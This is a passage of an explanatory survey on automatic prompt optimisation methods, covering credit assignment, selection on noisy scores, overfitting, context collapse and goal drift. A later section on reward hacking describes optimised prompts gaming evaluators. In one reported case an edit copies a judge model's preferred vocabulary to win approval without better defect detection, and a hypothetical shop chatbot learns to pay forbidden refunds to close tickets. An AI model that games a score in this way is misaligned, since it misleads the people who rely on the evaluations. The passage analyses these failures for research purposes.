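The model then writes eight edited scaffolds. COEVO tests them and the current scaffold on the tasks from the latest training step, with the weights frozen. A new scaffold replaces the current one only if it moves the measurements in the intended direction and keeps the reward within a set tolerance. In one training run, 11 of 20 editing attempts changed the scaffold. Early edits added rules for choosing a strategy. Later, when the model was attending heavily to those sentences and its entropy was low, an edit changed "must invoke" to "consider invoking" in the advice about a code tool.

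Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on AIME 2025 under three prompts. It averaged 44.2% correct after training with COEVO, compared with 41.8% after training with the best fixed prompt. In both cases, much of what the model learned came from training the weights. They tested the editing rule more directly by comparing versions that all trained the weights but chose their edits differently. The full method scored 44.3%, compared with 42.0% when edits were chosen by entropy alone, 41.6% by reward alone and 40.2% by attention alone. With 30 problems and 12 attempts at each, the lead over reward alone is about ten correct answers. The idea is promising but has little evidence behind it so far. The method also requires access to the model's internal attention weights, which companies generally don't offer for their closed models.

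### Which instruction was at fault?

When an answer is wrong, the editor has to decide which part of the prompt, if any, caused it. Researchers call this credit assignment. Suppose the shop's prompt has a steps section and a format section:

- Steps: Add up the prices of the unworn shoes, then take off the discount.
- Format: Give the refund in one short sentence.

A customer returns £40 sandals bought with a 10% discount code. The chatbot subtracts £10 instead of 10% and replies that she will get 30 back. The staff-approved answer is £36.00. The steps section caused the mistake because it doesn't specify that the discount is a percentage. But the critic flags the missing pound sign and attributes the failure to the format section. The editor adds an instruction to write amounts in pounds and pence, and the chatbot now offers her £30.00, which is still £6 too low.

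This edit may well pass the acceptance test. Suppose the chatbot got five of ten refund questions right. In three others the amount was correct but lacked the pound sign, and in two the discount was wrong. If the evaluator requires an exact match, the edit raises the score from five to eight. The format instruction is useful, but the higher score seems to confirm a diagnosis that was wrong about the discount. If the critic continues to attribute the errors to format, the editor may next add an instruction not to show working. A model that does sums by writing them out could then get refunds wrong that it previously got right.

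Something similar happened when GEPA was tested on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares 250 answers before and after GEPA edited the prompt. Eighteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. An audit found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. The winning prompt required a clean final answer in a box, which the scoring software could read. In three of the four answers that got worse, the final answer was missing or cut off. The gain is useful to anyone who needs answers in that format, but it is poor evidence that the editor understood the mathematics.

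PE2 and GEPA both rely on a model to work out the cause of a failure by reading. Ye and colleagues describe runs on arithmetic in unusual bases in which the editor's output called the prompt correct and the label wrong, although the meta-prompt stated that the labels were absolutely correct. GEPA has a further difficulty because it picks the module to edit in rotation. If the first search fails when it is the answering module's turn, the editor can only change the answering module's prompt to cope with bad documents. That workaround will pass the acceptance test if it improves results on the batch.

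*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) uses a separate model call to sort the criticism before any editing begins. The call divides the errors into poor wording, a bad strategy and the choice of the wrong strategy for the task, and each kind goes to a different part of the system. In the refund example, one part of the system would handle a faulty strategy, but the call could still misclassify the discount error as a wording problem.

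Comparing several runs gives the model more evidence. In *CANTANTE* (2026), which deals with multi-agent systems, a model reads runs of the same query under different prompts and gives each agent a credit between −1 and +1. In an example from the instructions, an early agent makes a mistake and receives −1, a critic agent that misses the mistake gets some of the blame, and the formatter that passes it on is not treated as the cause. The shop's critic failed to distinguish between causing a mistake and passing it on.

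A more direct test is to remove an instruction and see what happens. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) splits the prompt into units and hides each one in turn while the target model retries the questions it got wrong. For unit u, the change in loss is

average over failures of [ L(without u) − L(with u) ]

where the loss L can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The method blends this figure with the unit's score from earlier rounds. In the refund example, hiding the format section would leave the discount error in place, so its figure would be 0. If the chatbot worked out the percentage correctly once the steps section was hidden, that section's figure would be −1.

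With this loss, the test can find a harmful instruction but not a missing one. The model got every question in the set wrong, so L(with u) is already 1, and hiding a unit can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged. If the shop's prompt had never mentioned discounts, hiding each line in turn might have changed nothing. The target model also samples its answers at random, so it would get some of these questions right on a second attempt whatever was hidden, which makes harmless instructions look harmful.

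The diagnosis also depends on which examples the editor reads. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing them. Showing only failures raised accuracy on one set of maths problems from 34.0% to 67.7%, but lowered it by 3.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Alternating the evidence worked best on HotpotQA, and no strategy was best on every test. One strategy left the original GPQA prompt unchanged and still scored 1.1 points higher than the separate baseline run, so a difference of about a point on that test may be noise.

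### Which edits help which tasks

Studying many edits together might show which kinds tend to work. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected the logs of three optimisers working with five models on 11 benchmarks. They describe the data as around 20,000 records of a prompt, a question and whether the answer was correct, but in their data section they report 19,803 comparisons between one prompt and its successor. The main analysis uses the 2,095 comparisons from DSPy, a framework for building and tuning systems of model calls. The other 17,708 come from TextGrad and GEPA and serve as a looser check.

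Gong and Wen classified the edits in three ways. GPT-4o scored every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant material and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. Software counted words, worked examples and terms such as "first" and "then". Search patterns picked out four families of inserted phrases. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared how accuracy changed after edits that increased the feature and after edits that did not.

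A plain comparison would be misleading, because an optimiser might add reminders mainly to long prompts, which might behave differently anyway. They therefore estimated e(X), the probability that an edit would have the feature given the state X of the earlier prompt, and weighted the edits:

w = P(feature) / e(X) for an edit with the feature

w = P(no feature) / (1 − e(X)) for an edit without it

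Edits of a kind that was unlikely in the circumstances are given more weight. The table shows the resulting differences, in percentage points, for the four families of phrases. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. "Sequential" tasks involve operations in order, such as joining the last letters of words, and "multi-hop" tasks require several linked facts.

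| Inserted phrases | Commonsense | Maths | Logic | Sequential | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to reason ("think through") | +1.1 | −4.8 | +2.6 | +4.5 | +3.1 |
| Reminders ("make sure to", "do not") | +1.1 | −10.3* | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Calls for brevity ("concisely", "simple") | −1.1 | 0.0 | −8.3* | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Explicit steps ("step 1", "first … then") | 0.0 | +3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

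Two of the features that GPT-4o scored also remained significant after the correction, both on sequential tasks. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points, and edits that added irrelevant material with a loss of 6.0 points.

These four findings have weaknesses. The maths result comes mostly from MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K, which had only 14 edits of that kind. Average accuracy on the maths benchmarks was also 97% before editing, so edits could lower it far more than they could raise it. Both sequential results come from the last-letters task alone, although Gong and Wen claim in their conclusion that at least two datasets support every finding. They use word count as a stand-in for irrelevant material, yet longer prompts on that task went with a gain of 9.7 points. The finding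 about brevity and logic looks more reliable because it has the same sign in both logic datasets.

The table doesn't establish whether adding explicit steps helps. The difference is exactly zero in four of the five groups, probably because the optimisers hardly ever inserted numbered steps there. Counting words such as "first" and "then" instead shows gains of 7.5 points on sequential tasks and 4.5 on logic, and losses of 5.1 on multi-hop tasks and 4.4 on maths. None of these four differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The pattern makes some sense, because joining letters has an obvious order that a prompt can give for every question, whereas the facts needed for a multi-hop question differ each time.

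Gong and Wen also ran a small experiment in which they edited the prompt themselves, adding a request for structured reasoning and a marker for the final answer. With this edit, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 28% to 60% on 25 GSM8K questions. On 25 last-letters questions, the number of correct answers rose from zero to one. So a request to reason can help with maths, even though similar phrases written by optimisers coincided with lower scores. Some of the gain may come from the marker, which could have made the answers easier to score.

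Gong and Wen's analysis supports only the claim that certain edits and improvements on certain tasks occur together. They say so in the body of the paper, but their title promises an explanation of why prompt optimisation works, and their abstract claims that the edits "improve" the tasks. Their weighting can correct for things they measured, such as the length of the earlier prompt, but not for the optimiser's history. If an optimiser adds reminders when a prompt is already performing poorly, reminders will be associated with poor results even if they do no harm. Different kinds of edit also appear together. Reminders and appeals to reason did so in 24% of the comparisons, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. To find out, someone would have to insert one kind of phrase at a time into randomly chosen prompts and leave the rest of each prompt unchanged.

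## Why repeated editing is unstable

Even when the acceptance test admits only prompts that score higher than the current one, the score can rise for many rounds while the prompt gets no better, and a prompt that worked well can fail after one more edit. Four mechanisms can cause this. The acceptance test may select a prompt that scored higher by chance. The editor may fit the prompt to the failures it has just read and break answers that were right before. It may lose detail when it rewrites a long prompt as a whole. It may also keep adding text that has no effect. These mechanisms need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

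### Selecting on noise

Suppose an editor writes ten equally good prompts, each of which would get 70% of all possible tasks right. The evaluator tests each prompt on 24 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 24) ≈ 0.094

or about 9 points. The highest of ten independent scores lies, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

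1.54 × 9.4 ≈ 14 points

The winner therefore seems to get about 84% of tasks right, although it is no better than the other nine. On new tasks, its score would probably fall to around 70%.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of candidates. With 100 equally good prompts instead of ten, the winner's score would be about 21 points too high, rather than 14. With ten prompts and 96 tasks instead of 24, it would be only 7 points too high. The calculation assumes independent scores, but prompts tested on the same 24 tasks tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the exaggeration from 14 points to about 10.

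A lucky score also makes it harder for later candidates to win. If the current winner got 20 of the 24 tasks right, a new prompt with a true success rate of 75% replaces it only by getting at least 21 right, which happens about 12% of the time. An early lucky score can therefore stall the process even while the editor is still producing better prompts.

SPLICE, a method from Amazon Web Services, divides a prompt into sections and searches for better versions of those that people have not locked. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) report a case in *SPLICE* where almost all of the search's apparent gain was luck. The task, SST-5, is to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. In three control runs with different random seeds, average accuracy on the 300 validation examples used for selection rose from 54.0% to 59.9%. On a separate test set, it rose from 56.2% to 56.3%.

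Luck alone could easily produce a rise of that size. With 300 examples, the standard error is about 2.9 points. Such a run tests roughly 150 prompts, and if all were equally good and their scores independent, the best would score 7 or 8 points above its true accuracy. Acharya and colleagues themselves call the result selection on noise. In their main comparison, SPLICE did better on the same task and model, averaging 59.2% on the test set against 56.3% for the best published alternative. But the baseline prompt in that comparison scored 44.6%, whereas the control runs started from a prompt that scored 56.2%, so part of SPLICE's advantage may come from its starting prompt.

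SPLICE tests each prompt once, keeps that score while the prompt remains a candidate, and lets old prompts compete with their edited versions. These rules prevent a lower-scoring edit from replacing a good prompt. They also prevent the best validation score from ever falling, whatever the editor writes, so a validation curve without dips is not evidence of progress.

The alternative is to test every surviving prompt again on fresh examples. That would eventually expose lucky scores, but one unlucky test could eliminate the best prompt. For a search that keeps four prompts and writes three variants of each, Acharya and colleagues calculate that a retest needs at least 145 examples for their bound to put the chance of losing more than 20 points in a round below 5%.

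A better safeguard is an acceptance test on examples the editor has never read, followed by a final test on a held-out set that nobody has used for selection. The sets must be separate because each acceptance decision makes the first set less independent of the prompts being tested. Acharya and colleagues calculate that, with 500 examples, the measured score of one prompt lies within 6.1 points of its true rate with 95% confidence. For about 1,000 prompts fixed in advance, the margin is 10.3 points. But earlier scores influence what an editor writes next, and the margin that allows for this is over 24 points. That is too wide to be useful, so in practice only the final test can determine whether the prompt improved. Without any outside score, revision can continue indefinitely with no evidence of whether it helps.

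Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, try to make better use of a small validation set. Their method chooses among up to ten candidate prompts using 30 validation examples. It draws 30 examples from that set at random, allowing repeats, and records which candidate scores highest. It repeats this 20 times and selects the candidate that scored highest most often. Adding this step to GEPA raised accuracy on a tweet classification task from 68.6% to 72.2%.

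Redrawing the same 30 examples can't supply new information, though, and a prompt that scored well by luck on the original set will tend to win on the redraws too. ESPO's accuracy stayed between 73.8% and 74.8% as the number of draws varied from one to 30, a range well within the 3.8-point margin of error. Liu and colleagues also found that a wider variety of candidates lowered GEPA's accuracy to 67.4%, which they attribute to unreliable selection, but adding the redraws to that version raised accuracy only to 67.6%. More validation examples would be a safer remedy.

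Selecting prompts by noisy scores can also exaggerate a real improvement. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to edit two system prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Judge models scored the citations from 0 to 1, and a wrong answer scored 0. GEPA learned from 24 tasks and selected prompts on another 24, and the held-out test had 500. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

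| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on held-out tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Seed 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Seed 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three runs improved the agent on topics it had not seen, by 0.107 on average. But the gap between the validation gain and the gain on unseen topics varied almost fivefold across runs, and in the first run the validation gain alone would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 2.6. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to small-sample selection with a noisy judge, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. The first run produced seven candidates, and if all seven were equally good, the highest average score would be expected to be about 0.08 too high.

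In a smaller experiment with two seeds per version, averaging three scores from the judge halved the difference between seeds, from 0.037 to 0.018. It did not improve the average held-out gain, and it tripled the cost of judging. Averaging makes the judge more consistent, but the selection still depends on the same 24 tasks.

### Overfitting to recent failures

An editor that reads only failures may not notice what the prompt already does well. In the shoe shop, adding the word "unworn" fixed five answers about worn shoes and spoiled two about shoes that fell apart. If the next batch of failures contains only the faulty shoes, the editor might remove the word. It could keep adding and removing it for many rounds, each time fixing only the latest failures.

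In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy can fall when a model keeps revising a prompt from hard cases without checking the easy ones. In their example, accuracy rose to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, by which time the prompt had grown to over 1,000 tokens. They suggest that instructions added for a difficult counting problem can interfere when the model only has to count some apples.

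Feedback from correct answers can make the prompt worse instead of balancing this out. In the same paper's most striking example, a prompt's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9% after one revision based on a failure, and fell to 38.5% after one based on a success. A wider comparison, averaged over three runs on each task, shows a much smaller effect.

| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
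|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback from successes only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback from both | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback from failures, no check on easy cases | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Full STEVE method | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Feedback from successes left GSM8K almost unchanged and lowered the other two scores by about two points. This makes sense, because a critic asked to improve a prompt that has just worked has no error to explain and may suggest an unnecessary change. The advantage of feedback from failures over mixed feedback is less certain, because the mixed-feedback figures are identical to those Xu and colleagues report for TextGrad. TextGrad has no check on easy cases, so the mixed-feedback row may differ from the full method in more than the feedback.

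Successes may still be useful for showing the editor what to leave alone. SPLICE asks its critic to list both what failed and what worked, so that the editor can preserve the latter. The STEVE method keeps successes out of the feedback and uses them in its acceptance test instead. In each round, it compares three candidates with the current prompt and accepts one only if

I > λ × R

Here, I is the rise in accuracy on four questions that the current prompt gets wrong. R is the fall in accuracy on 20 questions drawn from those the starting prompt got right, or zero if accuracy does not fall. The weight λ starts at 1.5 and increases by 0.1 each round, so the test becomes stricter.

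The choice of λ matters because a good prompt has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose the current prompt gets 80% of all questions right, and a candidate fixes one of the four failures but breaks two of the 20 successes. Then I is 0.25 and R is 0.10. In the first round, the candidate passes, since 0.25 is more than 1.5 × 0.10. But if the same proportions hold for all questions, the overall change in accuracy is

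0.2 × 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.03

The accepted prompt is three points worse. By the twelfth round, λ is 2.6 and the test narrowly rejects the same candidate. λ would have to be 4 to break even at 80% accuracy. Since I is based on only four questions, a single lucky answer can change it by 25 points.

Despite this weakness, the full method scored between 1.7 and 3.5 points higher than the version without the check. Across ten tasks and three editor models, TextGrad ended below its starting prompt in five of 30 cases, while STEVE never did. The version without the check also finished well above the starting prompt on all three tasks in the table, so the fall to 73.2% is probably not typical. As a further safeguard, STEVE keeps every intermediate prompt and chooses among them at the end using a separate validation set, so it can return to an earlier prompt if later edits make the prompt worse.

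Giving the editor a memory of earlier criticism is another way to reduce the influence of the latest batch. Acharya and colleagues tried this in SPLICE, with three runs per setting. Test accuracy on SST-5 was 56.2% without memory and 55.3%, 56.3% and 55.8% when the editor saw the last two, five and ten entries. These differences are too small to be meaningful with so few runs. The ten-entry version did worse than the five-entry one on the validation set in all three pairs of runs and stopped after less than half as many steps.

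A cap on edits per round limits how much one batch of failures can change the prompt. E-SPL (Evolutionary System Prompt Learning) uses such a cap. SkillOpt, which Lumer and colleagues describe as a related method, also limits its edits, checks them on validation examples and prevents the editor from adding values specific to one task.

Capping the number of lines changed per round can help because each changed line adds to the risk of error, as each step of a task does. If each changed line has a 5% chance of breaking something, changing two lines in a round instead of ten lowers the chance of damage from about 40% to about 10%. A small edit also makes it easier to tell which change raised or lowered the score. But smaller edits need more rounds, and each extra round is another chance to accept an edit because of noise in the test scores. A cap works best when there are enough test examples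 to judge each small change.

### Losing detail in a rewrite

An editor that returns a whole new prompt has to reproduce every instruction that should stay. If each rewrite preserves each instruction with 99% probability, about 55% of the original instructions remain after 60 rewrites.

The loss can also happen all at once, a failure called context collapse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed it in an agent working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve applications such as email and a file system. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps notes on useful strategies and rewrites them as it works.

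| Notes | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7 |
| At step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| One step later | 122 | 57.1 |

One rewrite removed more than 99% of the notes and left the agent less accurate than it was with no notes. Zhang and colleagues present this as a case study, so it does not show how often such collapses occur. Before the collapse, the 18,000 tokens of notes had improved accuracy by only three points. An acceptance test comparing accuracy before and after the rewrite could have caught the problem, as could a rule rejecting any sudden drop in length.

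A milder version of the problem is a drift towards short, generic prompts, which Zhang and colleagues call brevity bias. They cite work on writing software tests in which repeated optimisation kept producing nearly the same general instruction. Such a prompt leaves out the details that a specialised task needs.

Their method, ACE, edits parts of the prompt instead of rewriting all of it. It stores the prompt as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the model. One model call attempts the tasks and marks which items were useful, another draws lessons from the results, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or revised items. Ordinary software then merges these items into the list. In the shoe shop, editing the item on returns would leave the item on politeness unchanged, because no model would have to copy it out.

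Zhang and colleagues report that ACE outperforms other methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. They attribute a substantial part of the improvement to itemised updates, but ACE differs from the other methods in several ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of those updates. Items that an update does not touch stay unchanged by design, regardless of the benchmark results.

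Itemised updates can produce items that contradict each other, as in the MPO example where the shop's prompt ended up with two time limits for returns. A list that keeps every item by default will also grow. ACE compares items by meaning and removes near-duplicates, but this does not remove useless items that are unique.

### Text that does nothing

An acceptance test can let useless text into a prompt. If an edit contains one helpful rule and ten sentences that have no effect, the rule raises the score and the whole edit is kept. The next editor may then treat the useless sentences as part of a successful prompt and add more like them.

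This seems to have happened in the deep-research agent's first run. The two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of the final text was a list of training questions with their answers. The validation score rose with the share of copied answers from one candidate to the next (correlation 0.83). The copied answers may have raised the score, but so may the useful rules about citations that GEPA added in the same series of edits.

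Lumer and colleagues separated the two by testing the final prompts on the 24 training questions, where the copied answers were most likely to help. The gain was 0.090, about the same as the 0.079 on unseen topics, and the agent's correctness score stayed at 0.92. The agent could probably already find these answers by searching.

Unused text in the prompt may even do harm. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics whose answers were in the prompt and 0.154 for the others. This comparison is only suggestive, because each group had 48 questions and the groups covered different topics. Two later candidates in the same run were even longer than the winner and scored lower on the validation tasks (0.805 and 0.840, compared with 0.874), but with 24 tasks, differences of that size could be chance.

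It is less clear that the copied answers can be deleted without loss. Lumer and colleagues removed them, along with two citation examples that contained answers, and tested the shortened prompts on 100 held-out tasks. The shortened prompts scored 0.731, the full ones 0.767, and the originals 0.684. The true difference between the shortened and full prompts could easily be zero or as large as 0.096.

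Simply limiting length is a crude remedy. When Liu and colleagues made GEPA write shorter prompts, average length over seven tasks fell from 1,878 to 1,171 characters, while average accuracy barely changed, from 70.91% to 71.00%. This suggests that much of the removed text had no effect on average. But accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 44.0% to 39.8%, so the limit may also have removed something useful there. These figures come from single runs. The stated limit was 1.2 times the length of the starting prompt, but most of the resulting prompts far exceeded it, so the limit apparently did not work as described.

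ESPO is designed to be more selective. It generates some candidate prompts using instructions to merge redundant rules or to soften and remove rules that the model applies too often, and it breaks ties in favor of the shorter prompt. Its prompts averaged 1,004 characters and 74.67% accuracy. ESPO also changes how the editor diagnoses errors and how it selects candidates, so the higher accuracy is not necessarily due to the shorter text.

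SPLICE can subtract a penalty from the validation score as the prompt grows longer than the original. But Acharya and colleagues set the penalty to zero in every reported run, so they report no evidence on whether the penalty works.

Zhang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of length, arguing that language models do well with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant. Both views can be right for different tasks. An agent that operates many applications may need pages of facts about them, whereas a model that classifies tweets needs only a few rules. A passage is worth keeping if it improves the model's answers. Removing it and retesting the model can show whether it does, provided the test has enough examples to detect a small loss.

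### How much runs differ

Some optimisers give consistent results across runs. Liu and colleagues ran GEPA and ESPO with three additional seeds on each of their seven tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 2.4 points for GEPA and 0.4 to 1.6 for ESPO. This variation is much smaller than the total improvement, since the starting prompts averaged 31% and GEPA's prompts averaged 71%.

The starting prompts explain much of this. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose bad ones, including one that told the model to refuse to answer. Almost any sensible edit improves such a prompt by far more than the noise in the test. SPLICE's control runs on SST-5 began with an already good prompt, so real improvements were harder to find and lucky scores had more influence. Editing may therefore look stable in the early rounds and become less reliable as the prompt improves.

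Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, offer further evidence of consistency. They tested three optimisers from the DSPy framework on checking claims against tables, using six models and four datasets. When the models reasoned step by step, an optimiser called MIPROv2 raised accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The three falls were all on the smallest test set, and each amounted to one or two of its 180 claims. The optimiser learned from only 100 examples, none from the fourth dataset, yet all six models improved on that dataset too.

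The same optimiser was much less consistent with ReAct, where the model could also query the tables with software. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 83.8% to 75.5% on one dataset and raised Gemma3-27B's from 52.9% to 63.6% on another. Good results with one way of using a model are therefore weak evidence that the optimiser will be as reliable with another.

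## How an edited prompt comes to serve a different goal

An optimiser that reliably raised the score on every dataset could still produce a prompt that the designer would reject, because the score may not reflect what the designer wants. For a prompt, goal misalignment is a mismatch between what the edited prompt makes the model pursue and what the designer intended. This is a different problem from selecting on noise, because more test cases will reveal a prompt that scored well by chance but not one that scores well on the wrong measure.

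An edited prompt can come to serve a different goal without any tampering. The proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, may reward the wrong thing. The goal of one subproblem may replace the goal of the whole task. Small edits may add up to a large change, or the editor may apply a lesson from past success too widely.

### A support agent that learns to pay

Suppose the shoe shop lets its chatbot pay refunds and scores it on closed tickets. A ticket counts as closed if the customer doesn't write again within two days. Customers often write again after a refusal and rarely do after a refund. The editor adds "Offer a refund if the customer seems unhappy" to the prompt, and the shop runs 100 tickets through the old and new versions.

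| Tickets | Number | Closed, old → new | Handled correctly, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 60 | 55 → 55 | 55 → 55 |
| Refund claims the policy allows | 25 | 25 → 25 | 25 → 25 |
| Refund claims the policy forbids | 15 | 3 → 15 | 15 → 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83 → 95 | 95 → 80 |

The proxy score rises by 12 points while the number of correctly handled tickets falls by 15. The acceptance test keeps the edit.

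A subproblem can cause the same result without that score. Suppose the shop divides each ticket into three steps and tests them separately: finding out what is wrong, checking the policy, and getting the customer to agree that the matter is settled. The last step fails most often, so the editor keeps revising it until the prompt tells the agent never to close a ticket while the customer is dissatisfied. The customer's agreement was supposed to follow from a correct decision, but the agent now makes whatever decision will get that agreement, which is usually a refund.

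The prompt could also get there gradually. Here is one rule over three rounds of editing:

1. Offer a refund only if the policy requires one.
2. Offer a refund only if the policy allows one.
3. Offer a refund only if the customer requests one.
4. Offer a refund before the customer requests one.

No round replaces more than two words, yet the last version has nothing to do with the policy.

Finally, suppose the shop sells a batch of boots with loose soles. Immediate refunds are the right response, and the editor adds to the prompt that early refunds resolve complaints. The sentence stays in the prompt after the batch sells out, and the agent later offers a full refund to a customer who only wanted different laces.

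### Exploiting a flawed score

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures with its Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator reduces many things people care about to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. In the shop, a ticket closed by good advice and a ticket closed by an undeserved refund both count as one. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. The paper adds a third force: the evaluator and the model adapt to each other and may end up with the same blind spots.

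They describe this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking, as an inevitable result of optimising under such compression. That seems too strong, because a single number can still rank answers correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If the shop's score were the correct score plus ten points, it would be inaccurate but harmless, because the best prompt would still come first.

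Wahi's framework, published in September 2026, compares three ways of optimising against a score: training the model's weights, editing its prompt, and selection, which samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi treats all three as ways of producing a policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the system gives each possible answer to each question. If J(π) is the average true reward and Ĵ(π) the average proxy score, the proxy gap is

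g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

In the refund example it goes from −0.12 to +0.15.

Wahi then measures how far the new policy has moved from the original policy π₀:

d(π, π₀) = average over questions of Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if answers that used to be rare become common.

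The main bound rests on an assumption, which is that some known, non-decreasing function ε limits the gap at every distance:

|g(π)| ≤ ε(d(π, π₀))

If a method can't move the policy further than D, its gap is at most ε(D). The proof takes two lines, but finding a useful ε for a real evaluator is much harder, and Wahi leaves that as a separate problem.

A second bound covers a special case, in which the scoring error on any single answer lies within a range of width M:

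|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(d(π, π₀) / 2)

The bound also requires the tasks, the two reward functions and the environment to stay the same. It holds because a small KL divergence limits how much probability can shift between answers.

The refund example shows how loose it can be. The error on one ticket lies between −1 and +1, so M is 2. Suppose the agent used to pay one in a hundred forbidden claims and now pays them all. Those claims are 15% of tickets, so

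d ≥ 0.15 × log(100) ≈ 0.69

At a distance of 0.69, the bound allows the gap to change by 2 × √(0.69/2) ≈ 1.17. The actual change was 0.27.

Even this loose guarantee is hard to obtain for prompts. Training can penalise the KL divergence directly, and selecting the best of n answers keeps it to at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. But limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits gives no useful limit on d, because one added line can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition may change hardly anything.

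The method that can move furthest from the original is not always the most vulnerable. Wahi gives a small counterexample in which three possible answers are all worthless and the original policy gives each with equal probability. The evaluator mistakenly awards one point to answer 2.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
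| Far | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The far policy moves about twenty times as far as the near one, but its gap shrinks because it moves away from the scoring error. The near policy's gap grows because it moves slightly towards the error. A limit on distance caps the size of the gap, but the actual size also depends on the direction of the change.

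If method B can produce every policy that method A can, then B's worst gap is at least as large as A's. Training might be able to produce every policy that prompting can, but someone would have to show this for the particular model and prompts. Even then, the size of the worst gap doesn't determine which exploits each method would find. In a few rounds, a prompt editor that reads a judge's comments could discover a shortcut that a training run never reaches.

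Wahi also works through an example with five invented answers, in which the original policy earns a true reward of 0.31. One evaluator overrates two rare, poor answers. Selecting from more and more samples raises the true reward to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as one of those rare answers dominates the selections. A restricted method that stands in for prompt editing can't concentrate on that answer and ends with a true reward of 0.60. The restriction gives no protection when another evaluator overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. In that case, the same method ends with a proxy score of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

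That exercise used no language model, and real prompts may behave differently from the stand-in. For evidence from real systems, Wahi cites Wahi's earlier study of prompt optimisation in production. One edit copied a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. In another case, wrong labels led the optimiser to remove correct compliance rules. These cases show that prompt editing can exploit a judge or follow a bad label, but they don't establish how often this happens or whether training would have done worse. The framework is most useful for challenging the assumption that prompt editing must be milder than training because it doesn't change the weights.

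### Limiting drift

An editor can guard against gradual change by limiting how far each edit moves the text. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, do this for questions that people type into small models on phones and similar devices. Before the model answers, specialist models may correct spelling, improve the wording or add a few facts. The system measures drift between the original text x and the edited text x′ as

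D(x, x′) = 1 − sim(x, x′)

sim = 0.5 × (matching runs of characters) + 0.3 × (shared letter triples and word pairs) + 0.2 × (shared words)

If an edit keeps fewer than 80% of the numbers, quotations, addresses and names, D increases. By default, the system rejects spelling corrections with a drift above 0.15 and rewordings with a drift above 0.08, but it relaxes both limits for badly written questions. The final text can't be more than 2.4 times as long as the original.

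With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, POaaS raised average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.7% to 66.0%. When Shim and colleagues randomly deleted 15% of the words, it raised accuracy from 40.2% to 47.6%. They tested removing the specialists but not the drift limits, so these gains aren't evidence that the limits themselves help.

The limits are also based on wording rather than meaning. Changing "unworn" to "worn" in "Customers can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery" gives a drift of about 0.12, so the limit for spelling corrections would allow it. POaaS has a separate model that checks whether a correction has dropped a constraint, and that model might catch this change.

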